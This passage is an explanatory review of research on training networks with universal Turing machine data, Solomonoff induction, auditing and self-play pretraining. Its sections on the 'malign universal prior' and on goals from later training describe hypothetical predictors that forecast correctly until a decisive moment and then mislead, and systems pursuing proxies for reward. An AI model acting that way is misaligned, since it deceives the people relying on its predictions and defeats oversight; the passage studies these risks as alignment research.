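A model with lower log-loss compresses the text into fewer bits, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x). The inequality holds for any computable predictor, including one that only counts letters, so it doesn't show that M̄(x) ever gets close to M(x).

Wan and Mei's second theorem concerns prediction with the ratio M(xa)/M(x). They replace both terms with their lower bounds and show that the result is roughly the model's own prediction. But two lower bounds don't determine a ratio. Suppose M(x) is 0.010 and M(xa) is 0.009, so the ideal prediction is 90%. Lower bounds of 0.005 and 0.001 are both valid, but their ratio gives a prediction of 20%.

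The argument also treats the trained model as part of the universal machine, so its weights add nothing to the length of a program. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, which theorists often ignore. Here the constant could be as large as the model, or billions of bits for a model with a billion parameters. If it is that large, calling the model an approximation to the universal prior does little to help researchers predict which patterns it gives higher probability.

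Researchers can directly test how well a language model predicts UTM data. The 2025 test of GPT-2 mentioned in the previous section used 10,000 binary sequences generated with an adapted version of DeepMind's code. The comparison included several sizes of GPT-2, a Transformer trained on UTM data, and a set of Markov models. The GPT-2 models read the sequences as zeros and ones separated by commas, and only their probabilities for those two digits counted.

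The Transformer trained on UTM data had the lowest total log-loss by a small margin. GPT-2, which was trained on web text, easily beat the Markov models. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. If scale brought language models closer to Solomonoff induction, one would expect a clearer trend.

The researcher did the work in a week and noted several limitations. The specially trained Transformer had completed 52,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 in the DeepMind experiment. Most sequences were short, so the early symbols dominated the totals. The experiment was meant to test whether the hypothesis would fail outright, and it didn't. But the researcher couldn't tell whether GPT-2 approximates Solomonoff induction or does something else that happens to work on this data. GPT-2 may have learned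 from text to continue repeated patterns, which would work well on the output of most random programs.

Testing this hypothesis requires data from a universal source, because the hypothesis is about the universal prior. Good results on data from a hidden Markov model would fit equally well with the alternative that Transformers mix simpler machines.

### Testing a theory of generalisation

Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data. Yet training tends to find solutions that generalise. Lucius Bushnaq has suggested that this happens because ordinary deep learning is a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, running time and memory.

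*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, treats each setting of a network's weights as a program. A simple function leaves many of the weights free to vary, so exponentially more settings produce it than produce a complicated function. Picking weights at random therefore favours simple functions before any data is seen, much as feeding coin tosses to a universal Turing machine favours short programs.

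Bushnaq (2025), in *Proof idea*, breaks the conjecture into six claims:

1. Solomonoff induction is the best way to predict the data, in the sense that its total error has a bound set by the length of the true program.
2. It stays close to optimal when it leaves out programs above a certain length, provided that the true program is simple.
3. It also does so with limits on time and memory, provided that some efficient program predicts the data well enough.
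4. The choice of UTM makes only a limited difference to this bounded version.
5. A Transformer or recurrent network that feeds its output back into its input is equivalent to a bounded UTM.
6. Bayesian learning over the weights of such a network is therefore a form of bounded Solomonoff induction.

Bushnaq thinks proofs of some of these claims already exist or need only small changes, but he calls the whole an early sketch that readers shouldn't take too seriously yet. Even a complete proof would cover only Bayesian learning, which weighs up all possible settings of the weights. Real training uses gradient descent, which starts from one setting and improves it in small steps.

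Hänni and Vaintrob object that this difference decides what a network can learn. In their example, the parity problem, a network must predict whether the number of ones in a secretly chosen subset of the input bits is odd or even. With 30 input bits there are about a billion possible subsets. The rule is a very short program, and a computer can find it from a few dozen examples by solving linear equations. But on random inputs, a guess at the subset that is wrong about even one bit does no better than chance, so gradient descent has no sequence of small improvements to follow. Vaintrob concludes that a network learns solutions it can reach from its starting point, which are often not the simplest ones. Bushnaq agreed that this matters and called his own account a simplified story.

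A long reply posted under *Proof idea* disputes the sixth claim on mathematical grounds. When the hypotheses form a list, as programs do, the limit on regret is the one given earlier, log(1/w), and program length enters only through the prior weight w. Neural network weights vary continuously, and then the regret also has a term that grows with the number of observations n:

regret ≈ log(1/w) + λ log n

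The learning coefficient λ depends on how many nearby settings of the weights fit almost as well as the best one. With enough data, the second term outgrows the first, and λ need not be related to program length. Rounding the weights to a finite number of digits would again give a list of possible settings. The bound would then hold for any prior, but researchers would still have to show that the prior over weights favours short programs.

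Bushnaq's conjecture concerns the preferences a network has before it sees any data, so a network that learned to favour short programs from UTM data would not support it. To test the conjecture, researchers would need data from which networks could not learn this preference. They could choose a program distribution in which many opening sequences can come from either a short program or a long one, with the two equally common but continuing differently. The ideal predictor would give each continuation a probability of 50%. If networks consistently gave more probability to the shorter program's continuation, the preference would come from their architecture or from gradient descent. If they gave more to whichever pattern was easier to learn in small steps, that would favour Vaintrob's account.

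Researchers could also train separate networks on single functions taken from random programs and record how many examples each network needs. The sampled program's length is an upper limit on the function's complexity. Bushnaq's idea implies that functions with short programs should generally need fewer examples, while Vaintrob's objection implies many exceptions like parity. Parity is enough for a single counterexample, but a universal source helps because it supplies functions of every kind, not just those a researcher thought to include.

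### From understanding networks to auditing them

An auditor examines one particular model, usually a language model with an unknown prior, and so cannot make the exact comparisons above. The auditor mostly gains better tools and better-founded expectations from this work.

A known source is useful for testing tools meant to read a network's internal states, because researchers can check the results against the right answer. Mikulik and colleagues used untrained LSTMs to show how such a tool can appear to succeed when there is nothing to find. They hoped that their method might one day sort AI systems into groups that compute in equivalent ways, so that a finding about one system would apply to its whole group. They noted that this would require test inputs covering a large enough share of the situations a system could meet, which becomes harder as systems become more complex.

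The prompting studies suggest that an innocent-looking prompt may have a strong effect, a strange-looking one may have an ordinary purpose, and a search over prompts can easily miss the most effective one. An audit that tries a few hundred plausible prompts and finds nothing wrong is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The coin experiments support this general caution, but they can't show how often such a search would miss a harmful behaviour in a real model.

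Some tests of Bayesian behaviour don't require a known prior. Suppose a model predicts a series of coin tosses whose order carries no information, and gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. For each possible result of that toss, researchers can check what chance of heads the model would give the toss after it. If the model is Bayesian, the average of those two chances, weighted by its own probabilities for the two results, must also be 60%. Falck and colleagues checked this property in leading language models and found systematic violations. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites their work and argues that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, which real models don't reach. An auditor's analysis that assumes Bayesian updating could therefore be wrong about the model being examined.

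## What does knowing the prior leave unknown?

A program distribution describes the data a network trained on, but an auditor wants to know how the network itself will behave. Training brings the network's predictions close to the prior's only on average, so they can differ greatly on particular inputs. The prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Some alignment researchers argue that even a predictor that matched the universal prior exactly could be dangerous.

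### How tightly training ties a network to its prior

Let M be the finite, rescaled prior behind a set of UTM data, and let π(x) be the probability that the network gives to a sequence x. The network's average log-loss exceeds the lowest possible average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(M ‖ π), which is the average of log₂(M(x)/π(x)) over sequences from the source. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so the divergence splits into a sum over openings:

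D(M ‖ π) = Σ M(h) d(h), summed over every opening h

Here M(h) is the probability that a sequence begins with h and then continues, and d(h) is the divergence between the ideal prediction after h and the network's. Because d(h) is never negative, errors after different openings can't cancel out, but each error is weighted by M(h). The training loss that Grau-Moya and colleagues derive has the same form, but it uses the frequency of each opening in the training sample instead of M(h).

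If A is a set of openings of the same length, it contributes M(A) times the average error on A to the average loss. Suppose that one sequence in a million starts with an opening in A, and that the network's average error on those sequences is 20 bits, roughly the error from giving the correct symbol a probability of one in a million. Even an error this large adds only 0.00002 bits to the average loss. If the total log-loss varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 10 bits (an invented figure), the average over a test set of 6,000 sequences has a standard error of 0.13 bits. That is thousands of times larger than A's contribution, which would be too small to detect.

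The same arithmetic applies to training. Each network in 2024 trained on 64 million sequences, or about 2²⁶. An opening with a prior probability of 2^(−40) has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing even once in a run of that size. Most possible inputs become this rare within a few symbols. BrainPhoque has 17 output symbols, so there are about 2 trillion possible ten-symbol openings, with an average probability below 2^(−40). The training data can contain at most 64 million of them, or 0.003%.

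Rare openings can be common as a group. There are a great many long random programs, and most of them print something that no other program in the training run prints, so a network with a low loss must predict reasonably well after unfamiliar openings in general. But a low loss doesn't guarantee a good prediction after any particular opening. A network could follow the prior closely everywhere except after a single opening of probability 2^(−40), and neither its training loss nor an ordinary test would reveal the exception. This matters for safety because the log-loss is an average over inputs sampled from the source, while a user or an attacker can pick any input.

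The universal prior itself has a much stronger property. For every computable source ν there is a constant c above zero such that

M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every sequence x

Mathematicians call this dominance, and Sterkenburg identifies it as the property that makes Solomonoff induction reliable. Dominance holds for every sequence, but divergence is an average over sequences, so a network can have a very small divergence from its source and still give some sequence almost no probability.

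### What fills the gap

When a sequence begins in a way that never appeared in training, a network's prediction depends on how its architecture and optimiser lead it to generalise from the beginnings that did. An explicit prior was meant to replace these implicit biases. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the biases matter when data are finite, but leave the theory of them outside the scope of their paper. They cite earlier evidence that networks favour simple functions before any training, and call this "greatly convenient" for approximating Solomonoff induction.

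The convenience depends on what "simple" means. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. The probability of each function roughly halved with each extra bit of its complexity, much as in the universal prior. However, they used a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which saves space by referring back to earlier blocks when they recur. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little use in treating this bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's.

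The BrainPhoque program `+[.+]`, which prints the numbers from 1 to 16, shows how far the two measures can diverge. The program has only five instructions, so its output is very simple by BrainPhoque's standard. But the output is complex by the standard of a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which relies on repetition, because no number occurs twice. A network trained on UTM data will see this sequence thousands of times and learn it. On unfamiliar inputs, though, what it treats as simple might depend on BrainPhoque, its own architecture or some mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from the program distribution alone.

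Researchers could look for the problem by training several networks on the same UTM data from different random starting weights and comparing their predictions after rare openings. The prior gives only one ideal prediction after each opening, so if the networks disagree, at least one of them is not following the prior. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they follow it, because networks with the same architecture can share the same error.

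### Checking small cases exactly

A defender of the technique can reply that the ideal prediction is impossible to compute only for large programs. If researchers limit the programs to a few instructions, they can run them all, add up the weights, and calculate the exact error after every opening, even rare ones.

With seven instructions there are 7^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so there are (7^(L+1) − 7)/6 programs with at most L instructions. The table shows how long a computer that executes a billion steps per second would take to run all of them for 1,000 steps each.

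| Maximum number of instructions | Number of programs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.7 million | 7 seconds |
| 12 | 16 billion | 4.5 hours |
| 16 | 39 trillion | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 9 × 10¹⁶ | about 3,000 years |

Skipping redundant programs and splitting the work across a data centre might extend the search beyond 20 instructions, but each additional instruction multiplies the work by seven. At 100 instructions, the cut-off that the 2024 team used when counting interesting programs, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁴ programs.

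An exact check at eight instructions would reveal little about how the network handles unfamiliar inputs if it had already seen the output of almost every program in training. Each eight-instruction program has a probability of about 1 in 5.8 million, so a run of 64 million sequences would include it about 11 times on average. Researchers could instead train on a much smaller sample, or withhold some programs, and measure the network's error on openings that did not appear in its training data. Repeating this at 6, 8, 10 and 12 instructions would show whether the error grows as programs get longer. A steady trend would be evidence about larger cases, but not proof, because programs with 50 instructions can do things that no program with 12 can.

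### The choice of machine

Even if a network followed its prior exactly, the prior would still depend on the machine that ran the programs. In BrainPhoque, the shortest program that prints 1 forever is `+[.]`, with four instructions. The shortest programs that print 0 forever have six, such as `+[>.<]`, because a loop stops when its current cell is zero, so the program has to keep a non-zero cell next to the one it prints. Each extra instruction divides a program's weight by seven, so each six-instruction program has 1/49 of the weight of `+[.]`. There are six of them, so counting only the shortest programs, an endless row of 1s starts out about eight times as probable as an endless row of 0s. Few people would call one row simpler than the other, and the difference in probability comes from a convention about when loops stop.

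The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine U can run an emulator for another machine V. If the emulator takes c bits, every program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, and so

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x) for every sequence x

The total log-loss on U is therefore at most c bits higher than on V, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, a constant of 100 bits comes to 0.0001 bits per symbol and hardly matters.

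On short data, the constant can decide the prediction. The ideal log-loss for 256 ones in BrainPhoque is at most 10.6 bits, so a constant of 100 bits would exceed all the information in the sequence, and an emulator for an ordinary programming language would take far more than 100 bits. The prediction of 97% for 0 after 01010101 assumed that the program for endless alternation was 10 bits long and the program for a switch to 1s was 15. On a machine with a built-in instruction for the switch, the lengths could be reversed, and the prediction would be 3%. Both machines are universal, and the eight symbols provide no evidence for one prediction over the other.

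Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If one chooses two machines first, the complexity per symbol becomes the same on both as sequences grow longer. But after choosing a sequence, one can pick two machines that make the difference in complexity as large as one likes. Even for two fixed machines, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. When the data come from a computable source, the predictions converge with probability one, but this doesn't rule out such sequences or a long period of disagreement.

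Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, sampling programs from a different distribution is exactly equivalent to generating them with fair coin tosses and running them on a different universal machine. Their sampler for interesting programs, for example, nearly doubled the frequency of the print instruction, from 14% to 27%, and halved that of each loop bracket. The resulting prior is still universal, but it favours different patterns. Sterkenburg uses a related theorem of his own to argue that it is unclear what a preference for short programs contributes to the success of these priors, since the same class of priors has many equivalent descriptions, some of which don't weight programs by length at all.

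An auditor can still know the prior, because the machine and the program distribution are available as code. The auditor can read off their oddities, as with the rows of 1s and 0s above, but can't infer much from the word "universal" or from a general statement that the network prefers simple explanations. A prior over Markov sources is equally explicit and has an exact predictor to compare the network with. The audit benefits from having an explicit prior, but the comparison is harder when that prior is universal.

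### Computable or universal, but not both

Sterkenburg's chapter examines whether one prediction method could be reliable for every computable pattern and also be computable itself. Putnam's argument rules this out for ordinary computable predictors. Solomonoff's theory, in the mathematician Leonid Levin's rigorous form, is an attempt to avoid this result by relaxing the second requirement, so that a computer need only approximate a quantity from below with estimates that never decrease. The universal prior meets this weaker standard and dominates every other prior that does.

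Predictions from the universal prior, however, don't meet even the weaker standard that a computer can approach their probabilities from below. Suppose they did. Then a computer could generate a sequence by adding 1s until the predictor's probability for another 1 rises above one half, adding a 0, and repeating these two steps forever. The probability must rise above one half each time because a sequence that continues with endless 1s is computable. The sequence generated this way is computable too, so a universal predictor should learn it, but the predictor would give the wrong symbol a probability above one half infinitely many times.

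Someone who computes better and better estimates must decide when to stop and use one. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, nobody can follow the procedure. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He adds that calling a predictor an approximation to Solomonoff induction is uninformative, because any computable predictor counts as one under some choice of universal machine and limits.

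Grau-Moya and colleagues specify their machine and its limits, so their prior is well defined, but it is no longer universal. If no program within the limits prints a given input, that input has probability zero, and the formula for the next symbol divides zero by zero. The network still produces 17 probabilities. Researchers have to explain these by looking at the architecture and the training process, as they do for the Transformers' failure on long sequences.

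In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the standard answers to these two difficulties conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge. Defenders usually answer machine dependence by saying that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and uncomputability by saying that computers can use approximations. But if a source's program fits within the limits on one machine and not on another, only the first machine's approximation is sure to settle on the right predictions. An audit therefore can't rely on more data to remove the effect of the choice of machine.

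### Could the universal prior itself be dangerous?

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a predictor that followed the universal prior faithfully might give great weight to programs that contain intelligent beings, and that those beings might manipulate its predictions. Other researchers call this the claim that the prior is "malign". His argument concerns the ideal predictor with no limit on running time, used by someone to make important decisions. It has roughly five steps:

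1. The universal prior penalises programs for their length but not for how long they take to run.
2. A short program can therefore simulate an entire universe with simple laws. Given enough time, intelligent life may evolve in it.
3. The program also needs a rule for turning some part of the simulated universe into output. Inhabitants who understood their own physics might suspect that their universe was a program of this kind, and work out which parts of it the simplest rules would read.
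4. They could then arrange for those parts to spell out the observations of a decision-maker in another universe, predict correctly for a long time, and change their predictions when a decision mattered to them.
5. An honest program for the same observations has to specify the decision-maker's universe and the exact position of a camera or other sensor within it. The inhabitants can find important decision-makers by searching, which takes running time but adds little to the length of the program. Their program could therefore be the shorter of the two.

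Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest program has 300 bits and the manipulative one has 280. Both fit the data perfectly up to the decision, so the manipulative program keeps an advantage of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. At the decision, the predictor is almost certain of a falsehood. It then observes the truth, takes a log-loss of about 20 bits and discards the manipulative program. This is consistent with the guarantees for Solomonoff induction, which allow a total regret of up to 300 bits relative to the honest program and don't determine when that regret occurs.

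Michael Cohen, who works on the safety of idealised agents that use the universal prior, disputes the third step. In a Turing machine with a write-only output tape, the output has no effect on the simulated world, so the inhabitants can't observe which of their actions change the output. In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he describes a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants would face 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) equally likely possibilities, and no amount of intelligence would help them guess better than chance. In his view, reasonable beings wouldn't spend resources on such a gamble.

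Christiano replied that the inhabitants could target many output rules at once instead of guessing one. Most rules produce garbage and don't matter. Of the rest, very few read the data from one ordinary camera, because picking out a camera in a universe takes a complicated rule. The inhabitants could target simpler rules, for instance by writing their message in the highest-energy events they could create or in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. They would only have to control a larger share of the possible outputs than an ordinary camera does by accident. He conceded that the camera has some advantages, because it exists earlier in history and in a world with fewer interesting structures to choose from, but he thought they were small. The dispute therefore depends on the relative weight of two sets of output rules, which neither of them can calculate.

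The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program cannot, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. They would have to reason approximately about what such a predictor would conclude. A version of this objection also applies to predictors with a time limit. Computing the exact prediction by brute force means running every program up to the limit, which takes far longer than any single program in the mixture is allowed to run.

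*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth became less sceptical of the argument. Solomonoff induction models the world as if the predictor were outside it. It does not assume that its observations come from a sensor attached to a computer or a brain, so specifying this takes extra bits. A hypothesis about a civilisation that seeks out decision-makers needs no extra bits for part of that specification. But the civilisation's universe must be simple, intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, and the inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care about influencing universes they can never visit. Wyeth also argues that the hypothesis loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. He sees no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

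David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the malign-prior argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. If he is right, switching from the universal prior to another wouldn't remove the problem. The debate remains open. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025, with titles that range from a flat statement that the prior is malign to "It's not a big deal".

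We don't have to decide who is right to assess the auditing claim. Christiano and his critics all know the universal prior's one-line definition, yet they disagree about what it would predict in an important case. So someone can know a prior exactly and still be unable to tell whether it is safe to follow.

### What the limit on running time rules out

Christiano's argument doesn't apply to the UTM data that researchers have used so far, because the programs run too briefly and have too little memory for simulated life to evolve, let alone study its own physics. In the 2024 experiment, each program stopped after 1,000 steps and had 200 memory cells, which hold about 100 bytes. A program that fills the output with 256 symbols has fewer than four steps for each symbol, including the step that prints it. Even a toy universe would exceed these limits. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares in which the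 next state of each square depends on its eight neighbours, a single update requires 800 look-ups, and BrainPhoque needs several steps for each.

Raising the step limit would at first allow ordinary computation, such as sorting, searching and simple learning algorithms. This wouldn't take very much computing power. With a limit of a billion steps, 64 million programs would need at most 6.4 × 10¹⁶ steps, or about two years on one processor that executes a billion steps per second. A simulated universe with evolving life would presumably need vastly more, but the argument doesn't include an estimate of how many steps would make the danger begin.

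A time limit also excludes some benign explanations. A commenter on Wyeth's post observes that simulating our universe takes an extreme amount of computation, so a predictor with a realistic limit couldn't include an exact model of it and would have to rely on approximations that need less. Another commenter regards this as harmless, because most of science consists of such approximations and the predictor would still have a regret bound relative to any efficient program. The first commenter worries that the best program within the limit might itself be a learning algorithm, possibly with goals of its own, which could predict well until a false prediction served those goals. A regret bound of 100 bits would allow about ten predictions that each give the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,000, and those could come when errors do the most harm.

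Sampling offers some further protection. A particular 60-bit program has a chance of about 1 in 17 billion of appearing in a run of 2²⁶ sequences, and even if it did appear, a single sequence would hardly affect the network. But Christiano thought that a simple universe hospitable to life might take only a handful of bits to specify, in which case sampling would not reliably exclude it. The protection would also weaken if researchers replaced random sampling with a learned program distribution that made rare programs common.

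The large Transformer from 2024 had six layers, so it could have learned only those regularities in the output that a short computation can detect, however long the programs ran. A small network trained on long-running programs might therefore be safer than the ideal predictor because it follows the prior less closely. But an auditor could then no longer rely on the prior and would have to go back to studying the network's own computation.

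### Goals from later training

After training a network to predict, developers of practical AI systems usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A prior over sequences describes what is likely to happen and contains no preference among outcomes. Two systems could make the same predictions about the effects of every action and still choose opposite actions because they had different goals.

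Reinforcement learning also removes the mathematical link between the network and the prior, because reward, unlike log-loss, needn't be at its best when the network's probabilities match the source. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original network, and in that case there is still an ideal result to compare with. If π(x) is the original probability of a response x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trade-off is

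new probability of x ∝ π(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

The original predictions remain in the formula, but reward can outweigh them. A response that was a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by about 14β. To predict the new system's behaviour, an auditor would need to know the reward for every response, including those that never came up in training. The formula also describes only the optimum, which a real network may not reach, just as it may not reach the minimum of the log-loss.

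*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* discusses this limit from the viewpoint of researchers who favour theories built on the universal prior. AIXI is a theoretical agent that predicts with that prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its predictions and goal are separate parts of the design, so a researcher can examine each. The post says that a pretrained network does resemble the predictive part, since it produces explicit probabilities, but that reinforcement learning produces behaviour with no explicit plan that a researcher could inspect.

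A commenter there objects that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers rewarded. The theory assumes that it does. The post's author replies that the two problems may overlap, because a malign hypothesis about where rewards come from could make AIXI behave much like a system with the wrong goal. The author also thinks systems trained on a very wide range of tasks might pursue reward fairly reliably, but lists several ways this could fail. For example, a system might learn to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training, and the difference might appear only when circumstances changed. Auditors would have to look for such a goal in the trained system's behaviour and internal workings, because the program distribution was fixed before any reward existed.

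## How much does this training advance general-purpose learning?

In four studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained networks on artificial sequences and measured how much this helped with real text, images, sound or puzzles. It helped in all four, though the networks were small by commercial standards. Three of the teams also tried programs drawn at random from a fixed universal prior, and in all three cases these gave worse results than the team's own source of sequences.

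Most results are in bits per byte, the average log-loss for each byte of a file. A byte has 256 possible values, so a network that gives them all the same probability has a loss of 8 bits per byte. Text, pictures and recordings are all stored as bytes, so researchers can test one network on all of them. In a zero-shot test, the network has had no training on real data, though it can still learn from the earlier bytes of the file it is predicting.

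### Data from random neural networks

A string of random characters contains nothing that a network could learn. Peter Bloem, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, starts from the idea that passing such a string through a random computation adds structure to it, such as characters that recur in predictable ways. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, he uses LSTMs with random weights as the computations:

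1. Fill a buffer with sequences of 512 characters. Half of them repeat a single character, and the other half are noise.
2. Create an LSTM with random weights, feed it some of the sequences, and replace them with its outputs. Reset a few to fresh noise or repetition.
3. Train a Transformer to predict another random selection from the buffer.
4. Go back to step 2 with a new LSTM.

A sequence can pass through many different LSTMs before it reaches the Transformer. Bloem proved that if some LSTM of a given size can carry out one step of a Turing machine, a random LSTM of that size has a nonzero probability of doing so. Enough passes could therefore reproduce any run of a universal Turing machine, but the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. He concedes that "universal" is "a slight overstatement" for the data he used.

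Bloem trained Transformers with 16 to 34 layers (roughly 28 million to 430 million parameters, judging by their dimensions) on about 20 million sequences each. As a baseline, he used a Markov model that predicts each character from up to five characters before it, with counts taken from the same 512-character context. The Transformers clearly beat this baseline on real data, including English Wikipedia and Linux source code, and larger ones did better. They did worse than the baseline on most of the simple artificial tests. One test repeats a pattern of six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse, so half of the sequence is fully predictable. Bloem's models didn't solve this task, though he points out that a truly universal model should have no trouble with it.

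Bloem then fine-tuned a 22-layer model by continuing its training on real data from either Wikipedia or the Linux code. It reached a good level of prediction about 1 million sequences sooner than the same model starting from random weights. Both ended at a similar level, and the remaining gap vanished at a higher learning rate, although training then became unstable at times. This comparison leaves out the 20 million artificial sequences the model was first trained on. If each of them takes as much compute as a real one, the model would have to save this much on about 20 separate tasks to make up for the compute used. Bloem's case for the method depends on reusing the model in this way.

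Bloem also tried the UTM from the 2024 DeepMind experiment as a source, with its limits on memory, program length and running time raised by factors of 10, 50 and 250. Random LSTMs worked better, even though the UTM took slightly longer per sequence at the highest setting. He suggests this may be because LSTMs run on a graphics processor, and so do more computation in the same time, or because the patterns they tend to produce are closer to those in text.

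### Rewarding programs that teach something

In September 2026, Aditya Cowsik, Kfir Dolev, Michael Li and colleagues returned to using a UTM, but had a second network choose the programs. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* describes two Transformers of the same design, both starting from random weights. One, the generator, writes programs for the UTM to run, and the other, the learner, trains to predict their outputs. The UTM resembles BrainPhoque but adds ten one-character shortcuts for common operations, such as setting a cell to zero, and an instruction that reads random bytes.

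The generator trains by reinforcement learning, so it needs a reward that identifies useful programs. The team first considered rewarding outputs that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by inserting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They settled on a reward for outputs that would move the learner's weights along the direction in which they have already been moving:

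r = | ⟨ ∇L(y; θₑ), Pₑ ⊙ (θ₍ₑ/₂₎ − θₑ) ⟩ |

Here y is the program's output, θₑ are the learner's weights in the current round e, and θ₍ₑ/₂₎ are its weights halfway through the training so far. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the log-loss on y would change with each weight. Pₑ scales each weight by the optimiser's current step size for it. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the angle brackets do the same and then add up the products.

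Suppose the learner has two weights and every scaling factor is 1. Since the halfway point, the first weight has increased by 2 and the second has not changed, so θ₍ₑ/₂₎ − θₑ is (−2, 0). The table gives the reward for three invented outputs.

| Output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A new pattern that builds on recent progress | (−0.5, 0.1) | 1.0 |
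| Mostly noise | (0.1, −3) | 0.2 |

The noisy output has by far the largest gradient, but nearly all of that gradient is on a weight that past training has not changed. The team expects the effects of noise to cancel out over many rounds, while patterns that recur across programs keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

Besides using the reward, the procedure penalizes the generator for moving too far from uniformly random programs, and trains both networks on old programs and on slightly altered copies of successful ones. To see how much the reward contributes, Cowsik and colleagues changed it in several ways and trained learners with 1 million parameters. These are some of their zero-shot results, in bits per byte.

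| Source of the programs | Web text | Melodies | Images | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with the full reward | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 | 2.29 |
| Generator with rewards shuffled between programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 | 2.50 |
| Uniformly random programs | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 | 3.02 |

Training on random programs helped the learner very little. On text and images, it did barely better than guessing. On the DNA file, it scored close to 3 bits per symbol, which is what guessing evenly among the file's eight symbols would score, so it had learned little more than which symbols appear.

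Shuffling gives each program the reward of some other program. The team stresses that this made the results much worse, which shows that it matters which programs get the reward. But on text, melodies and DNA, the shuffled version kept about three quarters of the improvement over random programs. Much of that improvement must therefore come from other parts of the procedure, perhaps the reuse and alteration of earlier programs. The published ablations vary only the reward, so they don't show which other parts are responsible.

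### How the loss fell with more computing power

The main claim is that performance on real data improves predictably as self-play uses more computing power. For each type of data, the team took the lowest loss achieved with each amount of compute C and fitted a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the level at which the loss would eventually stop falling, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss approaches it. The table compares the fitted exponents with published ones for networks trained on the same kind of data.

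| Data | Self-play | Training on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | none found |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

With an exponent of 0.123, ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the gap between the loss and E, and halving the gap takes about 280 times as much. The exponents for training on real text correspond to a 10% to 20% reduction for each tenfold increase in compute. Self-play's loss approaches a higher floor, though, so its faster reduction doesn't mean it would overtake training on real text. The fits are also sensitive to details. Converting the same images to bytes in a different way gave an exponent of 0.066 instead of 0.145.

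Simpler artificial data can still be better for a particular purpose. The team also trained networks on sequences from random context-free grammars, which are rules for building phrases inside other phrases. On text and code, where nesting is common, these networks did better than those trained through self-play, but they did much worse on images, music and speech.

All the self-play models had fewer than 25 million parameters and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time. The longest runs used about 34 billion bytes of generated data. Real data influenced the models indirectly, because the learning process had no natural way to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the team chose those that gave the lowest loss on samples of real web text and DNA. They acknowledge this as a limited leak, since the weights never trained on real data. DNA, one of the two types of data used for this tuning,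 is also the one whose exponent stands out most from the published values.

### Why the fixed prior did so much worse

For the fixed-prior comparison, the team sampled programs from a universal prior, using the same machine, shortcuts and real tuning data as in self-play. The loss fell much more slowly than it did with self-play. Both methods could in principle produce any computable sequence, so the difference is how often they produce sequences worth learning.

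The team measured this for some familiar number sequences. In 164 million programs from the fixed prior, they found 1,526 whose output was an arithmetic sequence, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that produced a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. In the self-play runs, the first examples of each had appeared by round 512, when a run has written about half a million new programs. The 2024 team had the same problem with its random programs. Neither team has shown that any particular kind of sequence causes the improvement on real data. Cowsik and colleagues suggest testing this by removing programs that produce a given kind of sequence from training.

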